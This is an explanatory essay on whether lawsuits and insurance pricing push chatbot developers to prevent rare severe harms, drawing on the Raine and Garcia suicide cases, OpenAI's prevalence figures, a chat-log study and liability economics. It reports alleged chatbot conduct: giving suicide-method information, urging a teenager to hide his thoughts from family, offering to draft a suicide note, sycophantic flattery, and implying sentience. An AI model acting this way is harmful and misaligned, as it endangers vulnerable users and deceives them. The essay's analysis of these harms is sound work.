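# Do lawsuits and insurance prices push developers to fix rare chatbot harms?

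## Rare chatbot harms and the incentive in question

Chatbots are computer programs that reply in ordinary language to what people type or say. The most widely used, ChatGPT, comes from the San Francisco company OpenAI, which counted more than a billion users in August 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI披露ChatGPT全球10亿用户画像* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's data. Most of them want practical guidance, help with writing, or information. A very small number of chatbot users have killed themselves, killed someone else or lost touch with reality after long exchanges, and families have been suing the developers since 2024. Besides the question of blame, these lawsuits raise the question of whether the prospect of paying for such harm gives developers enough financial incentive to prevent it.

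A rare chatbot harm is a severe injury or death to which a chatbot contributed, of a kind that affects a very small share of users. Suicide is the best documented, but others include psychotic episodes, killings and fatal drug doses. Fortune (2025) reported on seven lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for suicides and harmful delusions, even in people with no earlier mental health problems. Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* mentions a murder-suicide in Greenwich, Connecticut, in which the suspect had posted hours of ChatGPT conversations. Much of the legal dispute is over whether a chatbot that contributed to a harm can be said to have caused it.

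### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide in 2024 at age 14, had been using Character.AI, a service where people talk with chatbots that play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Google and the service's maker, Character Technologies. She alleges that a chatbot told her son to "come home" after he had expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it did not direct him to a helpline (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). The case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, ended in a settlement, so no jury weighed those claims.

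The public record in *Raine v. OpenAI* is much fuller. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), drafted by the law firm Edelson and the Tech Justice Law Project, alleges that ChatGPT became their son's closest confidant within months. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. Over the following months, the parents allege, ChatGPT answered his questions about methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and, five days before his death, offered to draft a suicide note. Arshad reported that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm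 content. The parents say the company let the conversations continue anyway.

Adam's parents blame the design of GPT-4o, the model he used. It had a persistent memory, a humanlike manner and a strong tendency to agree with users and flatter them, known as sycophancy. The parents allege that OpenAI rushed the model out to stay ahead of Google and other rivals, and that its valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion as a result. Whether or not a jury would believe that, a company has to weigh any threat of damages against what it gains by releasing a model early.

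In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that a full reading of his chats showed the program had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) adds that he also told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI also blamed "misuse" of the product, because its terms of use forbid asking for advice about self-harm, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the parents had quoted selected passages that "require more context".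 It filed the transcripts under seal, which kept them from the public, but the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The parents concede that ChatGPT sometimes added crisis resources to its answers, but they complain that it then continued the conversation. The hundred-odd referrals are not trivial, but it is unclear whether they were enough alongside 1,275 mentions of suicide. Message counts cannot settle the hard question of whether Adam would have lived if the product had behaved differently.

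### How often danger signs appear

Two deaths can't show how common such harms are. The best-known numbers come from OpenAI itself. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show each of three danger signs. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to Altman's figure cited in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, and more than 900 million by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Multiplying the estimated shares by the number of weekly users gives the head counts below.

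| Sign during a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 900 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The last column assumes that the October shares still held in February. This is a guess, because OpenAI's update gave a new user count but no new shares. If the billion users of August 2026 were all weekly users, the counts would be 700,000, 1.5 million and 1.5 million. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, in October 2026, gave figures on usage time instead. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), teenage users average under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% use ChatGPT for more than three hours at a stretch.

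OpenAI attaches several cautions to its estimates. Some users show more than one sign, so the rows overlap and can't be added together. The detection system also makes mistakes, and when a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly distort the count. If the system wrongly flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million people counted each week would be false positives. The suicide figure for users also misses some people, because it relies on explicit signs and leaves out those who only hint. The weekly figures can't be multiplied by 52 to get yearly ones, because the same person may be counted in more than one week.

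According to the same release, OpenAI's new model had a 9% failure rate on a test of more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had chosen these conversations for their difficulty, and it warns that such error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. ABC7 News mistakenly reported that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time.

All these figures count people in distress, and they would be well above zero even if every chatbot behaved perfectly, because many people are already in distress when they start a conversation. Most people at high risk of suicide also survive. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention center, who estimated that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the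 next couple of years. Some of the people in OpenAI's count may be better off for the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz describe chatbots as a stand-in for mental health care that millions of people cannot get or afford, and warn that cutting someone off in a crisis may itself do harm. A court or an insurer would want to know how many people were injured who would otherwise have been safe. That number cannot be derived from the 0.15%, and it could be smaller by several orders of magnitude.

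### What the chat logs add

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about what chatbots write to people in trouble. The researchers collected the full chat logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, psychological harm from using a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Some volunteers answered a survey, others came through a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers defined 28 labels for user and chatbot behavior, had a language model apply them to every message, and checked a sample of 560 messages by hand. The model's agreement with the human readers was moderate. Two researchers also read all 81 messages that the model had labeled as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them.

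After those 69 messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, about seven cases, it encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Across the conversations, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, and they implied that they were sentient in all but one of the logs. One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

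Multiplying the 9.9% by the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate gives about 120,000, but this is not a valid estimate of how many people ChatGPT pushes toward self-harm each week. Moore and colleagues recruited people because something had gone wrong, then dropped any log that showed no sign of delusion, so users for whom the chatbot responded well had almost no chance of entering the sample. The 69 messages also came from at most 19 people, and probably fewer, so they are far from independent observations. Without a comparison group or medical records, the logs cannot show what effect the chatbot had. Moore and colleagues say the sample is not representative. It does establish that the failure the Raines allege has happened to other people, in transcripts that outsiders have read. To estimate a rate, researchers would also need the conversations that went well, which the companies hold.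 Moore and colleagues ask the companies to share anonymized records of harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

### Two kinds of rarity

The word "rare" covers two quite different situations, and money works differently in each.

Suppose a chatbot harm affects one user in ten million each year. An individual user would have little reason to think about it, but a company with a billion users should expect about 100 cases a year. If the cases are independent, the count will usually fall between 80 and 120, so the company can forecast the harm and budget for it. A fix is any change to the model, the product or the company's procedures that makes harm less likely or less severe. One that halved the risk would show up in the company's records, because the count would drop to around 50 within a year. At a startup with a million users, the same risk would produce one case a decade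 on average.

Other events, such as a chatbot helping someone carry out a mass killing, might happen to a company once or never. If the chance is 1% a year, the company has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident. Paying for a fix that halves the risk raises that chance to 95%. Ten years without an incident is therefore almost no evidence of whether the company was careful. An insurer has no past losses to work from, and when the event happens, it may cost more than the company owns.

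Suicides among ChatGPT users look like the first kind. But because users all talk to the same few models, a bad update can change millions of conversations at once, and cases that seemed independent will then rise together. GPT-4o was the model in Adam Raine's conversations and in most of those that Moore and colleagues collected. That is partly because it was ChatGPT's standard model for over a year, so the pattern is weak evidence about GPT-4o in particular, but it does show how many conversations one design can affect.

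### From a harm to a changed product

A tort is a civil wrong, as opposed to a crime, for which the victim can claim money, known as damages. The two kinds of tort claim that matter most for chatbots are negligence and strict product liability. Negligence makes a company liable for failing to take reasonable care. Strict product liability makes it liable for selling a defective product, without proof of carelessness. However, courts often decide whether a design is defective by weighing its risks against its benefits, which raises many of the same questions about care as negligence does. The Raines plead both, along with wrongful death, which lets relatives sue over a killing or a fatal accident.

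Companies commonly buy liability insurance against such claims. The insurer pays damages, and usually legal bills, up to a limit in return for a regular fee called the premium. Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to take care because the insurer now bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. But it can strengthen that incentive if the insurer charges careful companies less, which is called risk-based pricing, because a company can then save money by being safer even before anyone has been hurt.

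The incentive reaches the product only after several steps, and any of them can fail. First, someone has to bring a claim over the harm. Adam Raine's parents had to learn what ChatGPT had written to him, connect it with his death, find lawyers and present their loss in a form that a court would hear. Many families never open the transcript. The company then has to pay, by verdict or settlement, and have the money to do so. OpenAI's defense shows how much room there is to dispute causation before that happens. California's courts have grouped *Raine* with other suits, which the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) lists under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the plaintiffs' lawyers planned to file more.

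Next, payments have to affect premiums. That requires an insurer willing to cover chatbots and able to tell safer ones from more dangerous ones. A company that pays losses out of its own funds (self-insurance) skips this step because it bears the cost directly. Finally, the premium or payment has to change the company's decisions. Someone must be able to identify a fix that would lower the bill, and the fix has to save more than it costs, including the users and revenue that a more cautious chatbot might lose.

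## How expected liability compares with the cost of a fix

American courts often call a company careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it could expect to prevent. Lawyers know this test as the Hand rule, after Learned Hand, the judge who wrote it as a formula in 1947. Care is due when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss. If a $1,000 valve removes a 1% chance of a $500,000 fire, the expected loss is $5,000, and leaving the valve out is negligent. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so in practice P has to mean the drop in probability that the precaution brings about.

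Economists treat care as something a company can buy more or less of. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, writes x for spending on care, p(x) for the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and h for the harm. The total cost to society is

x + p(x)h

and it is lowest at the point, x*, where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by exactly one dollar. A company that has to pay h after every accident bears the same total cost, so it will choose x* out of self-interest, without anyone telling it which fixes to make.

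### Care that courts cannot observe

Under strict liability the court only has to measure the harm. Under negligence it also has to determine x* and how much care the company took. If the court gets both right, the company again chooses x*, because spending less exposes it to damages and spending more gains it nothing.

Negligence and strict liability create different incentives when some of the care is hidden from courts. Shavell gives the example of how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. No court can observe that, so it can't be part of the standard of care. A driver who only wants to avoid a finding of negligence therefore has no reason to check, while a driver who must pay for every accident does. Much of the care that goes into a chatbot is also hard for courts to observe. A court can find out whether a company tested its model on conversations about suicide, but it will struggle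 to judge whether the testers looked hard for failures or stopped when the results were good enough to release.

A negligence rule also doesn't account for how much of a risky activity a company does, which Shavell calls the activity level. A company that has met the standard of care pays for its precautions but not for the accidents that still happen, so it does too much of the activity. A chatbot maker in that position could sign up another hundred million users, or encourage longer conversations, without paying for the additional deaths.

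Strict product liability would only partly solve these problems for the Raines and other families, because of how courts judge designs. Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, cite a large literature in which a design or warning "defect" is much the same as fault. A jury in a design or warning case still has to identify the missing fix.

### When the company pays for only some of the harm

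So far the company has paid for all the harm it was liable for. Suppose instead that it pays for only a fraction q, because some families never sue and others lose. It now minimizes

x + q·p(x)h

If q is one quarter, the company expects to pay $1 for every $4 of harm it causes, so it will stop spending on care even though another dollar would still prevent almost $4 of harm. Economists call this underdeterrence. The company's expected liability is lower than the harm, so some worthwhile fixes would cost the company more than they save it.

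The standard remedy is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the chance that the company has to pay for a harm of size h. A company that pays in one case out of four should pay four times the harm in that case, so that its expected payment equals the harm (q × (h/q) = h). The amount above the victim's loss is a form of punitive damages, which courts award to punish and deter. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability.

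US law, however, generally reserves punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Calandrillo (2012) considers this restriction unjustified if the goal is deterrence. Damages need to be multiplied whether a company escaped liability by luck or by hiding the evidence. Calandrillo also warns that juries may impose enormous awards because they find the conduct offensive. That can cause overdeterrence, where companies that fear liability withdraw useful products or make defensive changes that improve nobody's safety.

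The multiplier also depends on the chance of being punished, which nobody observes. In a case against the insurer State Farm, the Utah Supreme Court relied on testimony that the company would face punishment in at most one of every 50,000 cases, according to *The Conservative Split on Punitive Damages* (2003). Multiplying the $1 million of compensation by 50,000 would have given $50 billion. The punitive award was $145 million, and the US Supreme Court overturned it in 2003. The Court suggested that punitive damages of four times the compensation might be close to the constitutional limit, but it left room for higher ratios when an especially egregious act causes little measurable loss.

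### An illustrative example

In this hypothetical example, a chatbot with a billion users contributes to 100 deaths a year that would not otherwise have happened. Each death counts as a loss of $13 million, roughly the value that US government agencies place on preventing one. Families bring claims over 15% of the deaths, and the company pays 60% of those claims, at an average of $5 million each.

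- Harm: 100 × $13 million = $1.3 billion a year
- Expected liability: 100 × 0.15 × 0.60 × $5 million = $45 million a year

The harm is about 29 times the expected liability. Suppose a fix would halve the deaths at a cost of $100 million a year, including any revenue lost because the chatbot is more cautious. It would save society $650 million but save the company only $22.5 million in expected liability, so on these figures the company would not make the fix.

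At this level of liability, the developer would still make any equally effective fix that cost less than $22.5 million. Fixes costing between $22.5 million and $650 million would also be worth making, but they would cost the developer more than they saved it.

The table shows how much each number would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the company to gain from the $100 million fix.

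| Input | Starting value | Value at which the fix breaks even for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths that lead to a claim | 15% | 67% |
| Claims that the company pays | 60% | None; paying all of them gives a saving of $37.5 million |
| Average payment | $5 million | $22.2 million |
| Deaths a year | 100 | 444 |
| Share of deaths that the fix prevents | 50% | None; preventing all of them saves $45 million |
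| Yearly cost of the fix | $100 million | $22.5 million |

Winning more of the existing cases would not be enough, because even if every claim succeeded, 85 of the 100 deaths would still cost the company nothing. But smaller changes can add up. If 30% of the deaths led to claims and the average payment rose to $12 million, the fix would save the company $108 million.

The table leaves out the company's own legal bills. In an example in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) assume that each side spends a third of the amount in dispute. On that assumption, the fix would save the company $30 million instead of $22.5 million, still far less than it would cost.

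How long the benefit lasts makes more difference. If the $100 million were a single payment and the benefit continued, the company would recover its money in about four and a half years, or a little over six if it wanted a 10% return. Whether a fix lasts that long depends on the type of fix. A filter tuned to one model may be useless for the next, while a better set of test conversations can be reused across several models.

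The savings also depend on the legal rule. If courts applied a negligence standard perfectly and treated this fix as the care that was due, a company that made the fix would also escape liability for the remaining 50 deaths, so it would save the whole $45 million. The fix would then be worth its cost if at least 34% of the deaths led to claims, instead of 67%. Negligence has this advantage when few victims sue, but only if the court knows that the fix existed.

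Punitive damages could reverse the company's decision in this example, even within the constitutional limits. The full 1/q remedy would require about $144 million for each paid claim ($13 million divided by a q of 0.09), which courts are unlikely to award routinely. But a punitive award of four times the compensation would raise each payment to $25 million, and the fix would then save the company $112.5 million a year. It would be harder to ensure that the company paid punitive damages in every successful case, as this result requires, including those it settled and those in which it had been merely careless.

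### An event that happens once or never

The example works because the company has to pay for 100 deaths every year. A company has less incentive to prevent a rare catastrophe that would cost more than it can pay. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $1 trillion, and the company has $100 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion a year, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. A fix that halved the chance would be worth $5 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the company, even if every victim sued and won. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages it may owe.

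Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, faced potential claims on this scale, totaling at least $40 trillion according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. In a hypothetical case from an essay in Noema, an AI system kills a million people. Once the damages exceed the company's assets and insurance, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the disaster gets.

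Because such disasters are so rare, careless companies can also outcompete careful ones. Trout (2024) argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risk. If five companies each estimate the same unknown risk, the one with the lowest estimate will spend the least on safety, release first and gain customers. Years without an accident will then seem to confirm its estimate. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winning bidder overestimated the prize.

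Managers may not bear the same risk as the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists managers' incentives and short-term profits among the reasons companies take too little care. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, a chief executive who stays for five years has a 95% chance of leaving before it happens. Halving the yearly risk raises that chance to 97.5%, but the cost reduces profits in all five years.

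### Weil's proposal

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Weil therefore proposes that courts make developers pay beforehand, by adding punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

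Suppose a weakness in a product creates $1 billion a year of expected harm beyond what its maker could pay, and also causes about ten smaller accidents a year. A court could add $100 million to the damages for each smaller accident. The company would then pay about $1 billion a year for the catastrophic risk, and would save that amount by fixing the weakness.

In *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, which summarizes his proposal, Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing more of the small harm would also reduce the uninsurable risk. Most lawsuits over suicides linked to chatbots would probably qualify for little, because a filter that recognizes suicidal messages does nothing to stop a chatbot from helping someone make a weapon. A case might qualify for more if it showed that a model's safety training stops working in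 long conversations, because that failure could matter for both suicide and weapons risks.

Weil acknowledges serious legal obstacles. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and no court has based them on injuries that have not happened. Judges could not relax these rules for AI alone, so Weil thinks legislation is the more likely route. Trout adds in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the scheme may violate the constitutional right to due process and would force a change across all of tort law.

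The practical objections seem to be about whether juries can do what the proposal requires. Trout doubts that anyone can reliably identify small harms that are correlated with the large risks, and expects courts' estimates of the correlation to be improvised and erratic. A developer facing such unpredictable damages might find it safer to spend money on good lawyers than on good engineers. Weil also concedes that the scheme works badly if catastrophes arrive without smaller accidents first. It could even reward a company for preventing the smaller accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe in place. Weil's answer is to make the damages depend heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, but Trout thinks courts cannot estimate this.

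Trout would have the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of experts about the risk. The survey would pay people more for answers that turned out to be surprisingly common, a method designed to reward honesty. A developer's own answers would not count toward its fee. This would give companies a clearer price than a series of jury verdicts would, although Trout admits the method needs more testing. A crude price would do little good. For example, the US government once charged nuclear plants for indemnity according to their maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to run a plant more carefully once they had built it.

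Weil has maintained his position. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) rejects the view that liability should only fill gaps until regulators act. A Harvard College (2026) notice for a February talk lists the same punitive damages, along with strict liability and insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

### Whether product liability is needed at all

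These calculations count only the money a company pays through the courts. In their 2010 article, Polinsky and Shavell argue that for many widely sold products, other pressures already give companies most of their reason to make the products safe. Customers leave when a product hurts people. The painkiller Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died from contaminated capsules in 1982. The juice maker Odwalla lost 90% of its sales after an E. coli outbreak, and Audi's sales dropped by 69% after reports of sudden acceleration.

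Regulation adds to this pressure. New drugs go through several phases of trials, and a federal board investigates every civil aircraft accident. Polinsky and Shavell argue that the benefit of liability is only the safety it adds beyond what these pressures already produce, and they find little evidence that it adds any. Liability and legal costs for makers of small aircraft rose about ninefold from the 1970s to the 1980s, but two studies found no fall in fatal accidents attributable to the increase.

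Liability is also expensive. For every dollar that reaches a victim, the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal expenses. The aircraft maker Beech spent $18 million on insurance and defense between 1971 and 1976, of which about $3 million went to claimants. Higher prices can also drive people away from products that would have helped them. The Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?* warns that new products may be safer overall yet lose in court because their risks are unfamiliar. This concern has some merit for chatbots, because a jury hears about the user who died but not from the users who felt better after a conversation.

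Goldberg and Zipursky reply that Polinsky and Shavell have set a test that hardly any body of law could pass. Few studies exist, their data are poor, and two earlier reviews of the same evidence found it inconclusive. Aircraft and vaccines, which supply much of the evidence, are also unusual products. A plane that tends to crash is useless, so its maker would try to fix that problem even without lawsuits. Goldberg and Zipursky cite a 1991 study of cars, in which liability contributed to most of the safety improvements examined, and a 1983 study based on interviews with executives of large firms. The 1983 study found that liability influenced product design more than regulation or reputation did, although the executives often could not tell what the law required of them.

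They also object that Polinsky and Shavell judge the alternatives to lawsuits too leniently. Regulators are short of money and depend on companies for information. Customers learn slowly. Defective Firestone tires probably killed several hundred people over several years before the recall. Lawsuits also help reporters and regulators find out about dangers, so the other pressures might weaken without them. Even if liability only duplicated regulation, that would be as good a reason to abolish the regulation as the lawsuits.

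Goldberg and Zipursky disagree with Polinsky and Shavell partly about what tort law is for. Goldberg and Zipursky think that a woman whose toaster catches fire because its maker was careless has a right to hold the maker to account, whatever the effect on the accident rate. Polinsky and Shavell deliberately leave fairness out. On deterrence, Goldberg and Zipursky show that the evidence is too weak to justify abolishing liability, but not that liability has a large effect.

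The two sides are closer on chatbots than this suggests, because Polinsky and Shavell make exceptions. They expect the market to respond weakly when a harm is infrequent, hard to trace to the product, delayed or concealed. They also accept that the case for liability is stronger when the victim is a stranger, such as someone killed by a chatbot user, because strangers are not customers who can switch to a competitor. And when Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, no US agency reviewed chatbots before release as the Food and Drug Administration reviews the evidence for new drugs.

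### Reputation and a harm that users seldom see

The fix in the example cuts each user's yearly risk of death from one in ten million to one in twenty million. At $13 million a life, that is worth 65 cents a year to each user, and it costs the company 10 cents per user. Perfectly informed customers would happily pay for the fix, so in principle they could solve the problem themselves. But few people would compare chatbots over 65 cents a year, even if someone published the figures.

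However, damage to the company's reputation could justify the fix even if customers were less careful. The fix fell $77.5 million short of paying for itself. If only the deaths that lead to claims become public, the fix would prevent 7.5 damaging stories a year, so each story would have to cost the company about $10 million in profit to close the gap. If the company earned $10 a year from each user, it would have to lose about a million users per story, or 0.1% of a billion, which is far less than Tylenol lost after seven deaths.

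The comparison with Tylenol overstates the reputational pressure on chatbot developers, though. Anyone who bought those capsules could imagine being the next victim, and the cause was clear within days. When a death follows months of private conversation with a chatbot, the cause is open to dispute, and a user with no history of mental illness may conclude that the danger concerns other people. The fifteenth lawsuit of the year will also get less attention than the first, and customers may not notice if there are only seven the next year. A fix helps a company's reputation only if customers notice the improvement, or at least believe that its chatbot is safer than another company's.

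Trout, reviewing economic models of product safety, reports that the less customers can see of a product's safety, the further companies' care falls below the efficient level. Reputation can make up for some of the missing information, but it does so less well as competition increases. Some chatbot users also like the flattery and constant availability that the Raines blame for their son's death, so a company that removed these features might lose customers to a rival that kept them.

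A chatbot's reputation probably matters more to people who choose one for others. A school or employer choosing for thousands of people has a reason to ask about rare harms and can demand test results that no single user would request. Parents have the same reason to ask but usually lack the bargaining power to get those results. All of them depend on someone making the failures public, as Adam Raine's parents did through their lawsuit.

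## How a harm becomes a claim that a court will hear

The example in the last section assumed that families bring claims over 15% of deaths. Nobody has measured the real share for chatbots, but the best measurement from another field is much lower. Researchers in the Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed the records of about 30,000 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984, looked for injuries due to negligent care, and checked which patients had filed malpractice claims. Eight of the 280 patients with such injuries had filed one, or about 1.5% when weighted to represent the whole state (Localio and colleagues, 1991, *Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence*). Studdert and colleagues (2000) repeated the study in Utah and Colorado and found that 97% of the negligently injured patients had not sued.

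At a claiming rate of 1.5%, the developer's expected liability in the example would fall from $45 million a year to $4.5 million. The fix that halves the deaths would then save the developer only $2.25 million a year.

The rate for chatbot deaths is probably higher than that, because a family is more likely to sue over a dead teenager than over a typical injury in the hospital studies, which counted every negligent injury, including many from which patients soon recovered. In the New York study, most of the claims in the sample came from patients in whom reviewers had found no negligent injury. Lawsuits give doctors only a weak reason to take care if most careless doctors are never sued and some careful ones are.

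### From the transcript to the lawyer

Patients often never learn that a doctor made a mistake. A chatbot conversation, however, leaves a word-for-word record that relatives can read if they can get into the account. A lawyer can use the same record to judge the case before spending much money on it. This should increase the share of harms that lead to claims and help lawyers turn away cases in which the chatbot did nothing wrong.

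But users can delete their chats, and relatives may not know the password or think to look. California generally gives a family two years to sue over a wrongful death, so relatives who first open the account in the third year may be too late. The company also has the logs. OpenAI's defense in *Raine* relies on the full chat history. Bloomberg Law reported that this includes what Adam wrote about the years before he used ChatGPT. A lawyer who finds passages like that may decline the case.

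American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the award, often a third, and get nothing if they lose. With the example's 60% chance of winning $5 million, that share is worth $1 million on average, so a lawyer should refuse the case if preparing it would cost more than that. The first ChatGPT plaintiffs expected to go through terabytes of data and question many company employees and experts, according to their petition in San Francisco County Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Few families could pay for that work alone. The petition asked the court to handle eight cases together, which lets the lawyers do much of the work once.

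### The cases so far

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on February 3, 2026, and by then the group had grown to 12 cases. OpenAI supported the petition. Adam Raine's father and First County Bank, which represents the mother killed in the Greenwich murder-suicide, opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases, including *Raine*, the oldest, until a judge took over the group.

Five of the first eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The plaintiffs in the other three survived. Later suits cover a wider range of harm. One family blames ChatGPT for the schedule their daughter followed to reduce her epilepsy medication before she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida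 pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice led him to put off care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

The table lists the main cases as of early December 2026.

| Case | Court | Subject | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Federal, Florida | Suicide of a 14-year-old | Settled after the judge let most claims proceed |
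| *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431 | State, San Francisco | Suicides, delusions and the killing of Suzanne Adams | 12 cases joined in February 2026; lawyers expect more to join |
| Suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate | Federal, San Francisco | His suicide after he killed Adams, his mother | Judge refused in April 2026 to pause or dismiss it |
| Three suits over the Florida State University shooting | Federal, Florida | Mass shooting in April 2025 | OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them |
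| Florida's suit against OpenAI | State, Florida | Concerns similar to those of the eight states below | Filed June 2026 |
| Suits by eight other states | State courts in each | False claims of safety; children's data | Filed October 14, 2026 |

No chatbot death case is known to have reached a verdict. The rulings so far have mostly been on early motions, in which the company asks the judge to end or pause the case before anyone has tested the evidence. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides whether the law would then offer a remedy.

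A ruling that lets a lawsuit continue may not address whether the chatbot was to blame. In April 2026, Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported that Judge Richard Seeborg had let the Soelberg estate's case continue. OpenAI had argued only that the federal court should stand aside because Adams's estate was suing in state court over the same events. Seeborg decided the state case might not settle the federal one, and he did not rule on whether ChatGPT was to blame.

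In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim in *Garcia* that the company had inflicted emotional distress, but let the main claims go ahead. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but they don't have to follow it, and because the case settled, no appeals court will review it.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

Strict product liability applies only to products, and courts have long been reluctant to treat words as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom guide sued its publisher. A federal appeals court ruled that the ideas in a book are not a product. It said aeronautical charts were different, since other courts had treated them as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

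A chatbot resembles both. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that the claims concerned defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, and not the ideas it expressed. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, calls this distinction "completely nonsensical" in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog. He argues that nobody can discuss what is wrong with the app without discussing what it tells people. This is a fair criticism of claims about sycophancy, which is a matter of what the chatbot writes, but it is less convincing for a missing age check or an alarm that alerts nobody.

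OpenAI is contesting the point again in Florida, where it argues that ChatGPT can't be a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A win would remove strict liability but probably wouldn't end the case, since a negligence claim survived when a California judge dismissed product liability claims against social media companies in 2023. The families would have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and the company would have less reason to take precautions that a court can't observe.

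### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a person defamed in a Facebook post generally can't sue Facebook over it. The law has ended many suits against internet companies early, so it could have kept the chatbot cases out of court.

The argument against applying Section 230 is that ChatGPT writes its own replies, so the information does not come from someone else. The best argument for applying it is that a model responds to the user's request by recombining what other people wrote. Goldman has suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators", Reason reported. That would fit a user who dictates a libel and has the chatbot polish it, but it fits poorly when the chatbot adds unprompted encouragement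 that the user never wrote.

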